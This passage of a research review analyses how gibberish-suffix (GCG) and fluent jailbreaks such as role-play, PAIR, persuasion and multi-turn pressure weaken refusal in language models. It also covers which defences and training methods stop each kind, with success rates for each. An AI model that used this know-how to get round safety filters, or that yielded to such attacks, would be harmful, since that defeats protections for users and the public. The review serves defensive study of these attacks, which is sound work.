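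If this pattern is typical, GCG falls between two fluent attacks that differ more from each other than either does from GCG. But the decoded words come from individual examples. The probes also read the last token, where harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart, so they might classify DeepInception as safe only because the model is about to comply. He et al. report that the probes classify most attacks as safe in the first ten or so layers, but this is weak evidence of a common mechanism because the probes become reliable only after about the tenth layer.

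Existing methods should allow a more direct comparison, since Ben-Tov and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, as did Chowdhury and colleagues. Researchers could measure the request's dominance in a role-play prompt, and the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the assistant-start tokens under a GCG suffix. If both attacks reduced both measures, and restoring the request's contribution brought back refusal in each case, the attacks would probably share a route. If role-play left the request's contribution intact, they would not.

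## Whether the internal traces of different attacks are shared

GCG suffixes and role-plays both change what happens at the assistant-start tokens, but comparing a few attacks can't show whether jailbreaks in general have something in common there. Two studies compared dozens of attacks, and their results seem to conflict. Ball and colleagues found that a correction derived from one kind of jailbreak stops most other kinds, which suggests a shared mechanism. Kirch and colleagues' results suggest separate mechanisms, because the features that predict success for familiar attacks often give wrong predictions for a new one.

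### A vector for each jailbreak

Ball and colleagues applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. Their vector for each type $j$ is the average change that the jailbreak makes to the activation at the last token of the instruction:

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{a}_i^{\,j} - \mathbf{a}_i^{\,\text{plain}}\right).$$

They then steered the model with these vectors by rerunning prompts that had jailbroken it and subtracting one of the vectors at every token after the instruction. On average, 0% to 14% of the attacks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector. In three of the four models, subtracting the vector from GCG suffixes stopped every attack.

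The first version of the study, from June 2024, covered only Vicuna 13B. As an extra control, the researchers made a vector from Italian translations of requests, because translating them jailbroke Vicuna only 3.7% of the time. The table averages their results over twelve attack types, with 20 successful prompts for each.

| Vector subtracted | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| "Evil confidant" role-play | 0% |
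| Refusal suppression | 0.4% |
| AIM role-play | 4.2% |
| Request for a Wikipedia article | 13.3% |
| Italian translation | 37.9% |
| Random | 78.8% |

Vicuna still answered harmless questions after the subtraction, so the vectors did not just make it refuse everything.

That first version interprets the result in two ways. The abstract suggests that effective jailbreaks may work through similar mechanisms, but the introduction suggests different ones, because some types reduced the model's harmfulness signal much more than others. The first version also provides little evidence about gibberish, since its only GCG attack was one ready-made suffix that worked on fewer than 20% of requests and was not in the steering test. For the later version, the researchers optimised a suffix for each request, which made the GCG attack a fair test. In their 2026 abstract, Ball and colleagues say that diverse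 jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

### What a cosine of 0.5 means

Most pairs of jailbreak vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, while two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0. But every jailbreak vector starts from the same point, the average activation for plain requests. That alone makes the vectors similar, so these cosines don't necessarily show substantial overlap between the attacks.

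Let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be the distances from that point to the average activations for two attacks, and let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between the attacks. By the law of cosines,

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j) = \frac{d_i^2 + d_j^2 - d_{ij}^2}{2\,d_i\,d_j}.$$

If two attacks are as far from each other as each is from a plain request, the three points form an equilateral triangle and the cosine is exactly 0.5. Unrelated attacks could easily meet that condition, so the cosines are weak evidence of a common mechanism.

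The shared starting point also affects the steering test. Subtracting $\mathbf{v}_j$ pushes activations away from attack $j$ and towards plain harmful requests, which the model refuses. This may be why the Italian vector stopped so many attacks. Ball and colleagues attribute its effect to noise, but the random vector of the same length stopped far fewer.

The gap between the Italian vector and the jailbreak vectors is better evidence that successful attacks share something, but they may share only the reduced refusal that any success requires. The subtraction also covers the assistant-start tokens. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found that GCG suffixes have most of their effect at those tokens, and a strong enough push towards refusal there could stop an attack however it worked. The experiment shows that the same subtraction can reverse many attacks, but not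 that the attacks have a common cause.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

Kirch and colleagues looked for features that separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Their reported total of 10,800 prompts also includes the 300 unmodified requests, according to an appendix.

They trained probes, some linear and some small neural networks, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. When the test prompts used the same attack methods as the training prompts, the probes were over 80% accurate on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two.

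In the harder test, Kirch and colleagues trained each probe on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested it on the tenth. Mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and probes often did worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, on which the probes transferred better. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt, but acknowledge that there might be a universal feature their probes could not detect.

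Low success rates make this conclusion less certain. The median method worked on only 2% to 10% of requests for four of the models and on 26% for Mistral. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best method worked on only 42 of the 300 requests (14%). With so few successes, a probe has little data to train on, and its measured accuracy is imprecise.

The study is also a poor test of gibberish suffixes. Kirch and colleagues call their attacks "model-agnostic" and do not report searching for suffixes on the five models they tested. Their GCG prompts therefore probably used a suffix made for another model, and such suffixes often work less well. The most successful attack on each model, such as prefix injection or a role-play, was written in ordinary language. The failure to transfer is therefore mostly evidence that fluent attacks differ from one another.

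Another of their experiments suggests that some features are shared after all. They used probes trained on the full mix of attacks to adjust activations while models processed 100 plain harmful requests. Shifting the activations towards predicted jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and shifting them the other way reduced it, so the probes must have learned something that affects compliance even without a jailbreak.

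### How both results can be true

An invented example shows the two findings are compatible. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first, $x$, measures how far a prompt has moved the model away from refusal. The second, $y$, measures some other change. A plain request is at $(0, 0)$, and the model complies whenever $x + |y|$ exceeds 8.

| Prompt | $x$ | $y$ | $x + \lvert y\rvert$ | Result |
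|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 5 | 4 | 9 | Complies |
| Suffix B | 5 | 2 | 7 | Refuses |
| Role-play A | 5 | −4 | 9 | Complies |
| Role-play B | 5 | −2 | 7 | Refuses |

The average suffix vector is $(5, 3)$ and the average role-play vector is $(5, -3)$. Their cosine is $(25 - 9)/34$, or about 0.47, which is within the range Ball and colleagues found. Subtracting the role-play vector from suffix A gives $(0, 7)$, and subtracting the suffix vector from role-play A gives $(0, -7)$. The model refuses in both cases. Subtracting a random vector would change neither coordinate much, because it would mostly point in other directions.

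A probe trained on the two suffixes cannot use $x$ to tell them apart, because $x$ is 5 for both, so it learns that a prompt succeeds when $y$ is above 3. It predicts that both role-plays will fail, which is right for only one of them. It also ranks them in the wrong order, because the role-play that fails has the higher $y$. Moving the cutoff to −3, halfway between the two role-plays, would make the probe wrong about both.

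Both attacks need to move $x$ away from refusal, but this movement doesn't distinguish the prompts that succeed from those that fail. Steering can therefore detect a shared requirement that a probe for success misses. Neither method would show how each attack moves $x$.

### Recognising attacks and predicting success

A simpler explanation for a probe's failure on a new attack is that it may have learned to identify the attack method rather than what makes a particular prompt work. If one method works 90% of the time and another 10%, with equally many prompts of each, a probe can predict success with 90% accuracy just by identifying the method. This would not help it predict success for a method that was absent from its training data. Balancing the total number of successes and failures, as Kirch and colleagues did, does not remove this shortcut, because most of the successes still come from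 the stronger methods.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MechAudit-40*, measured this effect on five open models. Their 40 attacks include GCG, PAIR and persuasion, but also attacks through poisoned documents and tampered weights. They scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one (0.5 is chance). When they pooled all the attacks, activations predicted success with an AUROC of 0.656. When they measured prediction within each combination of attack and model, weighting the combinations equally, the AUROC fell to 0.512. Most of the apparent ability to predict success came from differences in success rates between the combinations. Similar differences may explain part, though probably not all, of the high accuracy that Kirch and colleagues found on familiar attacks.

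Detecting an attack was much easier than predicting whether it would work. A detector trained on 39 attacks distinguished the remaining one from harmless prompts with an average AUROC of 0.993. It caught 81.1% of the unseen attacks while flagging 0.70% of harmless prompts. Different attacks therefore leave traces similar enough for a single detector to recognise, even though those traces barely help predict success.

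But attacks can leave a shared trace without exploiting a shared weakness. Guo and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the wording of the prompts, and it detected 92.7% of unseen attacks on average, although it missed one attack entirely. The activations may therefore partly reflect unusual wording. They also contain information about the kind of attack. A summary of how they changed across layers was enough to assign 82.5% of unseen attacks to the correct one of eight categories, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Ball and colleagues reported similar groupings in the first version of their paper, with malicious personas in one cluster and rules about writing style in another.

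### What predicts success for gibberish

For GCG suffixes alone, the movement away from refusal does predict success. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models and tested them on the other requests. They split each suffix's effect into a push away from the refusal direction, which would be $x$ in the invented example, and a shift at right angles to it, which would be $|y|$.

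The push was the strongest predictor of success on three of the models. On Vicuna, a better predictor was how strongly the plain request activated the refusal direction. With the other measures at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2. The sideways shift had a smaller effect, raising the odds on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but lowering them on Vicuna and Llama 2.

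A strong correlation is unsurprising, since successful attacks must reduce refusal. The researchers therefore also changed the GCG search to favour suffixes with more push. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and stronger settings made it worse. Favouring the sideways shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%, in a smaller test. These gains are too small to show that the push matters more than the shift.

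If push predicted success equally well for fluent attacks, the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained could have learned it and should have transferred better. Their poor transfer suggests that push predicts success less well for fluent attacks, or that the probes relied on differences between methods instead. PAIR is a likely exception to the link between push and success, since Chua and colleagues saw it succeed with the refusal direction still active. Repeating the suffix analysis on role-play and persuasive prompts would help to settle whether the link holds for fluent attacks.

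*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* explains one jailbreak at a time instead of averaging. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few concepts that people can often interpret. Starting from a successful jailbreak, the method resets one concept at one token to its value in the plain request, and repeats this until the model's first word matches the first word of its original refusal. On a Llama model, this took six changes on average.

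In one example, a role-play prompt told the model that it was in "Developer Mode". The model refused again after two changes in a middle layer, which strengthened a concept related to harmful requests and weakened one related to harmless programming requests. The attack had apparently made the request seem both less harmful and more like ordinary coding. This is only one case, and the concept labels can be wrong. But the paper drew its jailbreaks from the dataset that Kirch and colleagues built, so researchers could check which concepts recur across attack methods.

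### More than one refusal direction

So far, "away from refusal" has meant movement along a single direction. *Minionese* describes a more complicated picture from Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. These families form what they call concept cones. If $\mathbf{r}_1, \dots, \mathbf{r}_k$ are the edges of a cone, it contains every combination

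$$\lambda_1 \mathbf{r}_1 + \dots + \lambda_k \mathbf{r}_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. Two attacks could therefore weaken refusal by acting on different edges. Researchers who measured only one direction might miss one of the attacks, or might record the same drop for both. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, adds that finding truly distinct mechanisms requires attention to nonlinear effects as well as to the angles between directions.

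The eleven refusal directions that Joad and colleagues extracted raise the same problem. Their cosines are similar to those of the jailbreak vectors, and most of them also shared a starting point, the same pool of harmless prompts. On a test set that mixed different kinds of refusal, removing one of these directions eliminated fewer than a quarter of the refusals in 27 of 33 combinations of direction and model. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories eliminated 70% to 87%.

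Joad and colleagues explain this by suggesting that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, alongside a larger number of specialised ones. Adding almost any of the directions strengthens refusal, so this intervention hides the differences between them. The steering test for jailbreaks could hide differences in the same way.

A stricter test would remove only an activation's component along another attack's vector, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction. In the invented example, removing suffix A's component along the role-play vector leaves about $(3.1, 5.1)$. The total is still above 8, so the suffix still works, even though subtracting the whole role-play vector stopped it. Removing the component along the suffix vector leaves about $(-0.4, 0.7)$, and the model refuses. If removing the role-play component from the activations of real GCG prompts restored refusal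 as reliably as removing the GCG component, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

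## Whether a defence against one kind stops the other

Subtracting a jailbreak vector can restore refusal in an experiment, but most practical defences screen or alter the prompt, or retrain the model. Several rely on a property that gibberish suffixes have and fluent jailbreaks seem to lack. If such a defence stops both kinds, either fluent jailbreaks also have the property or the defence works for another reason. Training is a more direct test of whether the two kinds share a weakness, because the accounts differ on whether training a model to resist one kind should help it resist the other.

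### What three defences assume

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a set limit. It catches only attacks that are improbable as text, as most GCG prompts are.

SmoothLLM assumes that attacks are fragile. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some of the characters in each copy at random, and collects the model's answer to each. If most of the answers are refusals, it returns a refusal. If not, it returns one of the other answers. Suppose the edits break the attack in any one copy with probability $\alpha$, independently of the other copies. With $N$ copies, the defence then succeeds with probability

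$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

For ten copies, this is about 99% if $\alpha$ is 0.8 and about 3% if $\alpha$ is 0.2. The vote almost always stops a moderately fragile attack but does very little against a sturdy one.

Erase-and-check assumes that the attack can be cut out of the prompt, usually from the end. It deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and passes each shortened prompt to a safety filter. If the filter flags any version, the defence blocks the prompt. When the suffix fits within the limit, one of these versions is the plain request, such as the question about cutting down a stop sign, so the defence catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches plain requests.

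That guarantee holds whether or not the suffix is fluent. An AutoDAN suffix should pass a perplexity filter because it is fluent, but erase-and-check should still catch it because the suffix can be removed. The three defences therefore test different properties of an attack, and only the perplexity filter tests whether it is gibberish.

### The August 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues tested these assumptions in August 2026 on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and wrote down in advance how each defence should fail if its assumption was wrong. Besides the three defences above, they tested two that also use a vote over altered copies of the prompt. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill in the gaps. Ji and colleagues' semantic smoothing rewords the prompt. The table shows attack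 success rates, as judged by a safety classifier.

| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% | 5% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.66% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |

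No defence changed the average by more than three percentage points. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the assumptions fail for fluent attacks, as they had predicted. For example, SmoothLLM's edits leave the meaning of a role-play intact, and a model that fills in the gaps will tend to reconstruct it.

The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret. A filter can only block prompts, not make a model more willing to answer them, yet Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter and DeepSeek's rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check. Unless the software did something beyond filtering, these increases must come from variation between runs or errors by the judge. That makes me doubt the 14-point rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, the result Pratap and colleagues emphasise most. They suggest that random typos disturb the surface features that trigger refusal in a weakly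 trained model. The rise has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is the largest of 30 comparisons, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under self-denoised smoothing is much less likely to be due to chance.

Many of the audit's 13,800 records also reuse the same 100 prompts, so they contain less information than 13,800 independent records would. Another 6,000 come from a separate test in which the attacker splits a harmful task over four turns of conversation. A monitor checked the conversation after each turn, but 42.10% of these attacks succeeded, and the monitor flagged only 12.11% of the successful ones. It also flagged 15.1% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. Without an undefended run of the same conversations, we can't tell how many attacks the monitor prevented.

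The prompts were already public, and nobody had adapted them to the defences, so a determined attacker could probably do better. The audit shows that these defences do little against one collection of fluent prompts on the two models that were vulnerable to it. But it included no gibberish attack, so it can't establish whether the same defences would have stopped GCG on those models, which is a more serious limit for comparing the two kinds of jailbreak.

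### Fluent attacks that break anyway

Older studies compare the two kinds directly. Chao and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues, each tested defences on both GCG and PAIR prompts. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) did the same using GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*. The table shows success rates before and after each defence.

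| Study | Model | Defence | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Vicuna | Perplexity filter | 56% to 3% | 88% to 81% |
| Chao and colleagues | Vicuna | SmoothLLM | 56% to 5% | 88% to 39% |
| Ji and colleagues | Vicuna | SmoothLLM (character swaps) | 100% to 0% | 100% to 46% |
| Ji and colleagues | Vicuna | Erase-and-check | 100% to 0% | 100% to 10% |
| Chao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Perplexity filter | 57% to 1% | 51% to 17% |
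| Chao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | SmoothLLM | 57% to 0% | 51% to 10% |
| Addepalli and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | SmoothLLM | 47% to 0% | 71% to 5% |

These models are obsolete, so the rates themselves are out of date, but comparing attacks on the same model is still useful. Every defence nearly eliminated GCG, and most also stopped many of the fluent PAIR attacks. Only the first row shows the pattern that the audit would lead us to expect, in which a defence stops GCG but not PAIR.

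One reason is that SmoothLLM makes all prompts harder to follow. Ji and colleagues also gave Vicuna harmless instructions with precise requirements, such as writing only in lower case. Vicuna met 46.8% of the requirements without the defence and 18.7% with its character swaps, a fall of 60%. PAIR's success fell by 54% under the same defence. Much of that fall could therefore be because the model follows any prompt less well, although the two measures are not strictly comparable. GCG's success fell much further, to zero, which supports the prediction that small edits break gibberish suffixes.

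Erase-and-check probably stops PAIR because it readily rejects prompts of any kind. It runs the safety filter on many versions of each prompt and rejects the prompt if even one version looks harmful. With this defence, Vicuna met only 22.9% of the requirements in the harmless instructions. The defence's success against PAIR is therefore no evidence that PAIR prompts contain a removable piece.

The GPT-3.5 results are harder to explain, because the same attacking model wrote the PAIR prompts for Vicuna and GPT-3.5, yet a perplexity filter blocked many more of the GPT-3.5 prompts. Addepalli and colleagues report a similar result for a defence that deletes words not found in a dictionary. This should barely change a fluent prompt, but it cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 71% to 18%.

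I suspect many of these PAIR prompts would have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. PAIR keeps revising a prompt until it works, so some of the prompts it selects succeeded partly by luck. Hughes and colleagues saw the same effect with random respelling. Resending these prompts unchanged would show how much of the fall in success rate is due to the defence.

Ji and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by running PAIR directly against the defended model. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 76% of requests without a defence, 48% with SmoothLLM's character swaps and 28% with erase-and-check. Both defences still helped, but SmoothLLM stopped only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

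### Naturally phrased questions

Some fluent attacks withstand SmoothLLM much better than PAIR does. Addepalli and colleagues had one model write answers to a harmful question and another write new questions to fit those answers. They didn't tell either model to produce a jailbreak, and the results read like ordinary questions. On GPT-3.5, at least one such question worked for 95% of the harmful requests, and SmoothLLM reduced this only to 82%. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that these questions are far more stable than existing attacks.

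However, each request had about 1,000 of these questions, and one success was enough. In a related test on the same model, 53% of requests had at least 100 successful questions and 89% had at least ten. Suppose each successful question were as fragile as a PAIR prompt, which survived SmoothLLM about 7% of the time (5 out of 71). A request with ten successful questions would then have a

$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^{10} \approx 0.52$$

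chance that at least one survives. With 100 successful questions, the chance would be over 99.9%. Combining these figures, at least 72% of requests should still have a working question after SmoothLLM, if the questions survive independently. The observed 82% is therefore compatible with natural questions that are individually no sturdier than PAIR prompts.

Zeng and colleagues tested three kinds of random character edit on their persuasive prompts. Under all three, the success rate stayed at 92% on Llama 2 and fell from 94% to between 76% and 88% on GPT-3.5. But those rates come from up to ten trials of 40 techniques, which give an attack many more chances to survive than a single PAIR prompt has. A fair comparison would give every attack the same number of prompts and report the share of individual prompts that survive.

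GPT-4o refused all the original harmful requests, but at least one natural question jailbroke it for 89% of them. The off-manifold account does not explain this, because the questions are in ordinary English. Addepalli and colleagues take it as a sign that safety training generalises poorly even to prompts close to its own examples. If so, mismatched generalization would cover small changes of wording as well as unusual encodings.

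### Is every jailbreak persuasion?

The defences so far act on the form of a prompt. Zeng and colleagues also tried to change how the model responds to it, by adding a system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before the user's message. It told the model that it is "not easily persuaded" and knows right from wrong. The table shows attack success rates before and after this addition.

| Attack | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
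|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 92% to 30% | 94% to 12% | 92% to 38% |
| PAIR | 30% to 14% | 42% to 0% | 54% to 14% |
| GCG | 16% to 4% | 86% to 0% | 0% to 0% |

The fall in GCG's success on GPT-3.5 is surprising because a gibberish suffix contains no recognisable argument. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the suffix may be persuasive to the model even though people can't understand it, and that all jailbreaks may be forms of persuasion. They point out that GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model start its reply with "Sure", which they describe as submissive. If they are right, both kinds of jailbreak exploit the same weakness, and training models to resist persuasion would protect against both.

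The instruction is aimed at persuasive prompts but also works against GCG, which is the right sort of evidence for a shared weakness. However, telling a model that it knows right from wrong is a general moral reminder that could make it more cautious about any harmful request. GCG prompts state the harmful request in plain English, so a more cautious model should refuse them easily.

Results from Ji and colleagues support this reading. One defence they tested shows the model a few examples of harmful requests and refusals, without mentioning persuasion. On Vicuna, it cut GCG's success from 100% to 8% and PAIR's from 100% to 24%. On Llama 2, it cut GCG's from 92% to 4% and PAIR's from 86% to 2%. A reminder to refuse is evidently enough to defeat most GCG suffixes on these models. The defence did little harm to ordinary use on Vicuna but severe harm on Llama 2, where the share of answers that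 a judge preferred to those of an older model fell from 90.4% to 16.2%.

The anti-persuasion instruction, by contrast, barely lowered GPT-4's score on a test of general conversation, from 8.97 to 8.85 out of 10. This is some evidence against the idea that the instruction just made the model refuse more. But the test does not measure how the model treats harmless requests that sound harmful, where excess caution would appear first.

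A third possible explanation is that adding any text to the prompt disrupts GCG suffixes, which are fragile. Zeng and colleagues could have separated the three explanations by testing three more instructions: one that mentions only persuasion, one that urges caution without mentioning persuasion, and one of similar length about something irrelevant. If GCG failed only against the first, their proposal would look much stronger.

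Their other defence adds little evidence that the two attacks share a weakness. They trained a model to summarise persuasive prompts as the underlying request, and it cut GCG's success on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 8%. But a summary of a GCG prompt will usually drop the gibberish, whether or not it was persuasive, and leave the plain request, which GPT-3.5 then refuses.

The paraphrasing experiments are evidence against the proposal. When Ji and colleagues paraphrased GCG prompts into readable English, few still worked, while PAIR prompts still worked much more often. If a suffix persuades the model, paraphrasing removes most of what makes it persuasive. Zeng and colleagues could reply that the suffix's message has no English equivalent, but then "persuasion" would mean little more than text that leads a model to comply, which would include every jailbreak by definition. I think general caution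 is the more likely explanation.

### Training on gibberish

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse known attacks. Of the three accounts, only the one based on competing objectives predicts that training on gibberish suffixes could also help much against fluent attacks.

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares many attacks and models, includes an early test. The researchers took the base version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and trained it on 180 GCG prompts. They kept updating these prompts during training so that the attacks adapted to the changing model. For each prompt $x$, the training minimised two losses,

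$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(\text{target opening} \mid x)\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p(\text{refusal} \mid x),$$

along with a third that preserved ordinary conversation. The first makes GCG's target opening less probable, and the second makes a fixed refusal more probable.

GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the new model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The new model also resisted every attack better than Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training. But the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, which both use fluent prompts. The researchers conclude that robust training may need several different kinds of attack.

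The partial carry-over does not show that the two kinds of attack exploit the same weakness. The training began with a base model, which did not already tend to refuse, and every GCG prompt contained a readable harmful request. The model would have learned to refuse such requests even if it had learned nothing about suffixes, and this alone could explain why it resisted PAIR better. Training a second copy on the same requests without suffixes would have shown what difference the suffixes made.

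The strong result against GCG may also generalise less than it appears to. The first loss is the direct opposite of the one GCG minimises, so training made the target opening hard to produce, and the researchers found that GCG could no longer reach a low loss on the trained model. PAIR does not depend on a fixed opening, so this part of the training hinders it less.

### Training on a mixture of attacks

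Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried a broader mixture in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 attacks from *HarmBench*, then tested only whether it would help make explosives. They trained three versions with different amounts of attack data and had people judge the answers.

| Attack | Before | 11% attack data | 15% attack data | 16% attack data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
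| PAIR | 0.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix from a random search | 100% | 97% | 51% | 0% |
| Plainly worded question | 100% | 10% | 50% | 60% |

PAIR rarely met the strict standard for success even before the training, so its fall to zero is weak evidence that the training helped. The results from a safety classifier are better evidence. It flagged 338 of the original model's answers under PAIR but only one from the three trained versions combined, and that one was a false alarm. Wang and colleagues are not surprised, since PAIR prompts resemble the attacks in the training data.

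The suffix search largely defeated the first version and often defeated the second. It failed on the third, although one answer was borderline and the researchers think a better-tuned search might succeed. The plainly worded question, which they found by hand, worked on all three. Each of its success rates comes from only ten answers, so the rise from 10% to 60% may be partly chance. Still, an ordinary question worked on the version that resisted suffixes, which fits the prediction from mismatched generalization that a correction carries over mainly to similar attacks.

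Both experiments are out of date as measurements of robustness, because GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are far behind current models and developers have had two years to improve their training. The results still show a useful pattern, in which protection was strongest against the attacks most like those in training.

### Training on altered activations

Newer methods alter the model's embeddings or activations during training and teach it to refuse anyway. This takes less compute than using GCG to search for attack prompts at every step. The alterations can imitate the internal effect of an attack without specifying the words that produce it, so developers don't have to choose between training on gibberish and training on fluent text.

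*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports that after such training in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the activations for harmful and harmless requests stayed apart at the last token of the prompt, and those for jailbreak prompts moved further from the harmless ones. Activations at that token mostly reflect whether the model is about to comply, so the shift does not show whether the training repaired one weakness or several.

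A more demanding version comes from Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They find a direction that controls refusal, remove it from the activations on harmful prompts, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the direction that the model has learned to use instead, remove both, and train again. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, each activation $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

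$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - Q Q^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

This method removes several directions at once, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed one. After repeated rounds, the model should have multiple independent ways to refuse, so an attack would have to suppress all of them.

Coalson and Hong tested the method on five models with six attacks, including GCG, PAIR and persuasion. The attacks' average success rate fell to 1.6%, which was 90.3% to 97.3% lower than for the original models. The trained models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, including some that sound harmful. This is the best evidence so far that one correction can protect against both kinds of jailbreak.

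Stopping both kinds of attack with one defence is weaker evidence that they exploit the same weakness. Coalson and Hong found that all six attacks reduced activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%, and infer that they suppress "a shared internal mechanism". But every successful attack has to overcome refusal somehow, so a model with several ways to refuse should be harder to jailbreak even if the attacks exploit different weaknesses. Their finding is also in tension with Chua and colleagues' observation that the refusal direction stayed active while a model read successful PAIR prompts.

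Other training methods in the same comparison protected unevenly. On Llama 2 7B, one of them cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 3.5% but PAIR's only from 11% to 9%. It also made the model more cautious, so that it answered 30% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, down from 72%. Despite this caution, PAIR's success rate fell by less than a fifth, while GCG's fell by over nine-tenths. If both attacks depended on one weakness that this training had repaired, PAIR's rate should have fallen far more.

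## How the two kinds fare against larger and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or obsolete, so the results may not hold for larger and newer ones. Comparing models of different sizes also helps test whether the two kinds of jailbreak exploit the same weakness. If they do, vulnerability to both should tend to rise or fall together as models grow. Wei and colleagues argued that scaling alone would fix neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization, and the off-manifold account gives little reason to expect scaling to help against gibberish.

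### Fluent attacks on larger models

*Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) tested an attack that asks a model how to prevent a harmful act and then asks it to contrast its answer with the opposite. On three sets of requests, larger models gave harmful answers more often than smaller ones from the same family, by about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points on average. The families included Llama 2 (7B and 70B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 2 (9B and 27B).

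An answer counted as harmful only if both GPT-4 and one of the researchers judged it harmful, a stricter standard than most studies use. But each set had only 50 requests, so a ten-point difference is about five requests per model. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following the instruction to draw a contrast. This fits competing objectives, because the better a model follows instructions, the more strongly that objective competes with refusal. It could also fit mismatched generalization, if safety training did not keep up with the model's ability to reason about opposites.

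In *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, Liu and Lin (2025) attacked models over several turns of conversation. They first asked harmless questions to build a personality profile of the model, then applied pressure suited to that profile, such as intimidation by an authority figure. The table shows success rates on 100 harmful requests, as scored by a judge based on GPT-4.

| Model size | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | GLM |
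|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 billion parameters | 96.0% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| 14 billion | 95.4% | 95.0% | Not tested |
| 32 billion | 96.3% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

Liu and Lin call this inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse, but the rates are essentially flat, so the extra size gave no visible protection. An attack that already works over 92% of the time has little room to improve, so a weaker version would have been a better test.

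The wider evidence is mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study that found larger models slightly harder for people to attack, but that study covered only three model sizes.

### Gibberish suffixes on larger models

Howe and colleagues ran GCG on two families of models. They began with models without safety training, which they had fine-tuned to classify text. Larger models resisted the attack better on only some tasks. On film reviews, GCG flipped almost every verdict of a 7.6-million-parameter model, but under 20% of a 12-billion-parameter model's. On spam, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than a 124-million-parameter one.

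The trend was clearer for safety-trained chat models. On Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, GCG's success fell steadily with size. Howe and colleagues counted only harmful requests that each model refused without an attack, which for the smallest model were only 55.6% of the total. They think larger models learn more from each safety example. When they trained classifiers against GCG attacks, the larger ones did need fewer examples to become robust.

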